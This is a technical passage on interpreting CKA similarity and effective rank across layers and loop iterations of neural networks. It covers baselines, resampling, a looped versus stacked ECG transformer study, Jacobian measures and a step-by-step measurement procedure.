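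Random matrices of the same size are a less suitable baseline. Their states are isotropic, so their participation ratio is much higher than that of most real layers. With 30 examples and 2,048 neurons, random matrices score 0.99, while the chance level for states with a participation ratio of 20 is 0.40. Murphy and colleagues also found that random numbers and shuffled brain data scored differently, even when the random numbers had the same mean and standard deviation as each real measurement. They suggest that ordinary CKA detects a general structure in brain responses. A simpler explanation is that shuffling preserves the correlations between measurements, and therefore the participation ratio, while independent random numbers do not.

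Beating the shuffled baseline is a weak result for two depths of the same model, which nearly always share some information about their inputs.

Resampling shows how much a score depends on the particular examples. For token states, the unit should again be the whole text, since drawing individual tokens would make the score look far more certain than it is. The usual bootstrap draws texts with replacement, which brings back most of the bias that debiased CKA removes. A sample of n texts drawn from n contains about n − 1 ordered pairs of identical texts, nearly as many as the diagonal entries that the debiased estimator leaves out. Drawing subsets without replacement, or leaving out a few texts at a time, avoids these duplicates. To compare two iterations, one should use the same subsets for both and measure the spread of the difference between their scores, because a text that raises one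 score will often raise the other.

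## Reading similarity and effective rank together

Reporting CKA and effective rank together narrows down what a step may have done. *Relevant and Irrelevant*, which uses both measures on small transformers, treats a low 1 − CKA between layers as a sign of a fixed point, and an effective rank that falls with depth as a sign that the network is discarding detail. These are reasonable first guesses, but each combination of values has several possible causes.

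If linear CKA between two layers is exactly 1, their effective ranks are equal, because one set of centred states is a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other and so has the same normalised spectrum. A change in effective rank therefore means that the layers differ by more than rotation and uniform scaling, even when CKA is close to 1. Effective rank can change greatly while CKA stays high. Suppose that a layer has one direction with variance 1 and 1,000 directions with variance 0.01 each. If the next layer keeps only the first direction, it loses 91% of the variance and the participation ratio falls from 110 to 1, but CKA between the two layers is still 0.95.

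Conversely, effective rank can stay the same when a layer changes which directions it uses. If a layer replaces ten directions of equal variance with ten others, also of equal variance but uncorrelated with the originals, the participation ratio stays at 10 while CKA falls to 0.

One can also join the two activation matrices side by side and compute the effective rank of the result. *DiverseDiT++* (2026), a study of transformers that generate images, notes that joining adds no new directions when CKA is 1 and roughly doubles the effective rank when CKA is 0. It interpolates between these cases as a heuristic, but the values in between depend on the spectrum. The four-example layers X and Y have a CKA of 0.99, so linear interpolation would give an increase of about 1%, but the unsquared entropy rank rises by 33%, from 1.76 to 2.34. It is safer to compute the joint rank directly, after scaling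 both matrices to the same total size.

### Four combinations

| CKA between steps | Effective rank | Possible explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Steady | The computation has finished; it has stalled; each step adds something new in small directions; all states rotate or shrink together | Score the output after each step; compare the increments and the norms |
| High | Falling | A dominant direction grows; many small directions shrink | Compare the singular values before normalising them; test whether the task needs the small directions |
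| Low | Steady | The step computes something useful; it overwrites useful content with irrelevant activity | Score the output before and after; try to predict the old states from the new ones |
| Low | Falling | The step groups examples as the task requires; it merges examples that the task must distinguish; a few extreme examples appear | Train the same classifier before and after; recompute both measures without the extreme examples |

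A residual stream can show high CKA between layers and a steady effective rank, the usual signs of stagnation, even when every layer does something new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, consider layers whose updates are unrelated to each other but have the same covariance. The state after layer i is the sum of i such updates, so CKA between layers i and j is i/j for i < j. In a 32-layer network, neighbouring layers have an average CKA of 0.90, and the last two layers have 0.97. The normalised spectrum stays the same because each update adds variance in the same proportions.

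In 16 language models, the average CKA between neighbouring layers ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The average CKA between neighbouring updates was 0.60 to 0.85 in the six models for which Gahtan and colleagues report it. They conclude that the states are highly similar both because updates accumulate and because the updates are correlated, and that this similarity does not show that the model leaves depth unused.

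When the effective rank falls but CKA stays high, the unnormalised singular values show whether the largest direction grew or the others weakened. For example, a network with the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1) could double its largest singular value to reach (20, 1, 1, 1) or halve the others to reach (10, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). These two spectra are identical after normalisation. The difference may matter little to a layer that normalises the length of its input, since growth in one direction then shrinks the rest.

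Low CKA is not a reliable sign of progress either. Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer character-level model that multiplied the carried state by a constant before adding each update. With a constant of 0.25, CKA between neighbouring layers fell to 0.52, compared with 0.96 for an ordinary residual stream, but the model's loss stayed at the level achieved by predicting each character from its overall frequency.

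A fall in rank may also be temporary. Gowda and Mittal tracked rank over training instead of depth. Of the runs whose rank fell and then recovered, 83% reached a loss below 0.001, compared with 35% of those whose rank stayed high throughout and 41% of those whose rank stayed low without collapsing completely. After adjustment for architecture, optimiser and other settings, runs with persistently low rank had lower odds of reaching that loss than runs with high rank, so the raw percentages partly reflect which settings produced each pattern.

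### A looped and a stacked model of heart recordings

Olszowiec and colleagues used both measures to compare a looped and a stacked transformer that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The looped model applies one block 12 times, and the stacked model has 12 separate blocks. They trained each model 20 times with the same data and training settings, on two tasks. One task was to choose among 5 broad diagnostic classes, and the other was to assign any of 44 narrower ones.

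Each recording has 12 channels of 1,000 measurements. Both models cut each recording into ten patches and represent each patch as a vector of 256 numbers. They also add a classification token, whose final state determines the diagnosis. Each row of the activation matrix holds this token's state for one recording.

| Measure | Looped, 44 classes | Stacked, 44 classes | Looped, 5 classes | Stacked, 5 classes |
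|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | AUC 0.847 | AUC 0.838 | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Participation ratio, peak | 33.8 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Participation ratio, end | 27.4 | 18.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Last relative step size | 0.104 | 0.212 | 0.118 | 0.209 |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a recording with a given diagnosis above one without it, averaged here over the diagnoses. The two models were equally accurate on 5 classes. On 44 classes the looped model was slightly better, by about five standard errors if the reported spreads are standard deviations over the 20 runs. Its encoder has 0.79 million parameters, compared with 9.47 million in the stacked model's.

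The participation ratio falls from its peak in both models. On the 44-class task it falls by 19% in the looped model and 21% in the stacked one, and on the 5-class task by 57% and 46%. Olszowiec and colleagues describe the stacked model's dimensionality as collapsing, and it does end with about a third fewer effective directions than the looped model on the 44-class task. But the models differ more in how many directions they use than in how many they lose. The stacked model's final value of 3.8 on the 5-class task is close to four, the most directions that five class means can span after centring. Its accuracy is no lower, so there is no evidence here that it lost information the task needs.

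Relative step size is another name for the relative change used earlier. The looped model's steps shrink steadily, but its last iteration still changes the state by about 10%, so the loop has not reached a fixed point.

Linear CKA between the looped and stacked models rises from 0.55 to 0.78 with depth on the 44-class task. Unrelated states with the same final participation ratios would have a CKA of only about 0.01 over all 2,198 test recordings, so chance does not explain these scores. For iterations 1 to 12, the best-matching layers were 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The models therefore pass through similar representations in the same order, though not at the same depths.

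A CKA of 0.78 would be easier to interpret next to the score for two stacked models from different training runs. If that score is also 0.78, sharing weights makes no difference to the final representation, but if it is 0.95, sharing weights does change the representation. Olszowiec and colleagues trained enough models to make this comparison but do not report it. They also infer that layers outside 3 to 10 contribute little because the best matches all fall inside that range, but a layer can be important without resembling any state of another model. The stacked model's last layer still changes the state by 21%.

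The paper repeats the linear CKA comparison with RBF CKA, the nearest-neighbour measure MKA, Procrustes distance and a version of CKA computed on the changes between steps. Three of the five measures rise with depth and then level off, while the one based on changes does not. The paper does not name the three, but they are probably linear CKA, RBF CKA and MKA, because Procrustes distance falls as similarity grows. Agreement with MKA would be more informative than agreement with RBF CKA, because RBF CKA follows linear CKA almost automatically when its bandwidth is wide, and the paper does not give the bandwidth.

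### CKA on increments

CKA on increments replaces each state z_t with the change z_t − z_{t−1}. Between two models, it measures the similarity of these changes rather than of the states themselves. Within one model, it can detect new computation that CKA on the accumulated states misses.

Suppose that a state has three neurons with activations (3u₁, 0, 0), using the perpendicular vectors from the earlier examples. One step adds 0.3u₂ to the second neuron, and the next adds 0.3u₃ to the third. CKA between the states after the first and second steps is 0.99995, and the participation ratio rises only from 1.02 to 1.04, so the second step looks negligible by both measures. But CKA between the increments is 0, because each step separated the examples in a different way.

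In the ECG study, the similarity between the looped model's increments rises from 0.65 to 0.99 with depth, while the stacked model's stays between 0.22 and 0.43. Olszowiec and colleagues attribute this to weight sharing, since a block that receives nearly the same state twice makes nearly the same update.

Iterations can have similar increments without being redundant. CKA ignores the size of the increments, so it is 1 if every update is 0.9 times the previous one. If the last update in such a loop were a tenth of the state's length, later updates would still move the state by about 90% of its current length. Increments should therefore be reported with their size relative to the state. Once a loop has converged, its increments may also be mostly rounding error, in which case their CKA means little.

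### What the Jacobian of one step adds

Step size and increments describe where the states went. The Jacobian describes what would have happened to slightly different states. It is the matrix of derivatives J_t = ∂z_t/∂z_{t−1}, and Olszowiec and colleagues compute three quantities from it:

- The spectral norm is the most that one step can amplify a small disturbance in any direction.
- The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue, which determines whether disturbances grow or fade if the same Jacobian applies repeatedly.
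- The logarithm of |det J_t| measures how much the step expands or contracts a small volume of states.

On the 44-class task, the mean spectral radius was 1.044 for the looped model and 1.430 for the stacked one, with spreads of 0.008 and 0.160 across recordings. The paper is inconsistent about these figures, elsewhere calling them spectral norms and giving the stacked model's mean as 2.430. The difference in spread is more useful because it means the looped model reacts to small changes in much the same way for every patient. The spectral radius is harder to interpret for the stacked model, which never applies the same block twice.

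A model can contract volume strongly without dimensional collapse. Summed over the steps, the log-determinant is −545 for the looped model and −74 for the stacked one, an average contraction per direction at each step of about 17% for the looped model and 2 to 3% for the stacked one. The looped model still has the higher participation ratio. This is possible because equal contraction in every direction leaves the participation ratio unchanged, and because the determinant gives as much weight to directions in which recordings hardly differ as to those in which they differ most.

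The study's Jacobian covers only the classification token and leaves out any disturbance that travels through the patches. Olszowiec and colleagues also tested artificial states eight times as far from the training mean as typical ones, and found that the separation between groups of these states fell by 0.8% over the looped model's iterations and 5.6% over the stacked model's layers. They recommend the looped model as the safer default for clinical use, but did not test either model on patients from another hospital or population.

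For a loop, a useful measure is the gain along the direction the state is already moving in. If d is the unit vector in that direction, the gain is ‖J_t d‖, which approximates the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's. In Krishna and colleagues' Sudoku model with attention, the median gain at step 16 was 0.83 for puzzles the model had already solved, 2.28 for those it solved later and 3.44 for those it never solved.

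The Jacobian of a single step is not enough to determine whether a disturbance will grow or shrink over many steps. In solved puzzles, a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grew at first in both models. After 16 steps, it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size in the model with attention but was still 1.9 times its original size in the model without attention.

### A blind spot that both measures share

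Suppose a step leaves the mean state unchanged and shrinks every centred state to a thousandth of its length. CKA between the states before and after the step is exactly 1, with the linear kernel or with an RBF kernel whose bandwidth follows the median distance. As in the earlier example of tokens crowding around one point, the normalised spectrum stays the same, and so does every effective rank computed from it. Together, the measures therefore give the same result as for a step that does nothing.

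The effect on the network depends on the mean. In the toy matrix from the beginning, the mean is (5, 5), and the state (8, 6) becomes (5.003, 5.001). Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 5 are about 0.03 apart. All four examples then round to (5, 5), and no later layer can distinguish them. If the mean is zero, a layer that normalises the length of each state will receive almost the same input as before, but its update will be a thousand times larger relative to the state it is added to.

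Several simple measures show the shrinkage. The relative residual, ‖HX‖/‖X‖, falls from 0.41 to 0.0004 in the toy example. The relative step size for (8, 6) is 0.32, and every singular value of the Jacobian is 0.001.

### A measurement procedure

The order of the steps matters, because each one can change the interpretation of those that follow.

1. Fix the rows. Decide whether a row is a text or a token, which tokens to include and at which point in the block to record the states. Use the same examples at every step.

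2. Inspect norms and outliers. Plot the lengths of the states, the relative residual and the largest channels at each depth. Gahtan and colleagues summarise CKA between all pairs of layers as an effective depth, which is 1 if all layers are alike and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. For the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B, it was 2.3, above the value of just under 2 expected from unrelated updates. Scaling every token's state to the same length before pooling reduced it to about 1.3, so the model changed from the least repetitive of the 16 to a fairly typical one. Averages can also hide individual tokens. In Kolokolov's model trained with one to six passes, the cosine distance between successive states was below 0.001 for only 11% of token states at the second pass and 65% at the eighth.

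3. Compute CKA and effective rank with shuffled baselines, and add CKA on increments and the unnormalised singular values. An untrained copy of the network is a useful second baseline, because the architecture alone produces much of the similarity. The effective depth of Llama-3.1-8B was 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights, while for Qwen3.5-2B it was 1.1 and 1.5.

4. Probe every step. Read the output after each one, or train a classifier on its states. *Inside the Loop* (2026) does this for looped models that follow a chain of links from one item to the next. In one training run, the sixth item could be read out after iteration 8 and the seventh only after iterations 10 to 12, so the late iterations were still extending the answer. Zhang and colleagues record the first iteration after which the decoded answer at each position stays the same. On one task that required multiplying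 a sequence of permutations, models trained with one iteration per token solved exactly one more position at each iteration.

5. Skip steps and measure the change in the output. In a loop, do this before the answer has settled. Zhang and colleagues prove that skipping iterations after a fixed point changes nothing, whatever the loop computed earlier. They also trained 64 small looped models whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. In the 50 models that solved enough of these inputs to test, skipping a single iteration never lost a solved example.

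Skipping a layer can reveal that a model relies on it even when similarity is high. In *AutoPruner*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) bypassed each layer of robot-control models and measured how much the predicted actions changed. Some layers had a strong effect even though their states were highly similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring layers have an average CKA of 0.96, Gahtan and colleagues skipped the layers that changed the direction of their input least. Perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8 with two layers skipped and to 56.1 with eight.

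Retraining a model after removing layers instead tests whether the task needs that many layers. Lin and colleagues cut one robot model from 32 layers to 4 and retrained it, and it still succeeded in 92.6% of trials on one set of tasks, down from 98.2%. They kept 24 layers for three other sets of tasks.

Removing two similar states and then restoring one can show whether they are interchangeable. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) applies this test to pairs of streams in a transformer with several parallel residual streams. In some pairs with high CKA, either stream could recover much of the lost predictive performance, while in others one stream contributed far more than the other.

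The damage is best compared within one architecture. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping a single layer harmed a fully looped model much more than an ordinary one, and that giving the looped model separate first and last layers restored its robustness.
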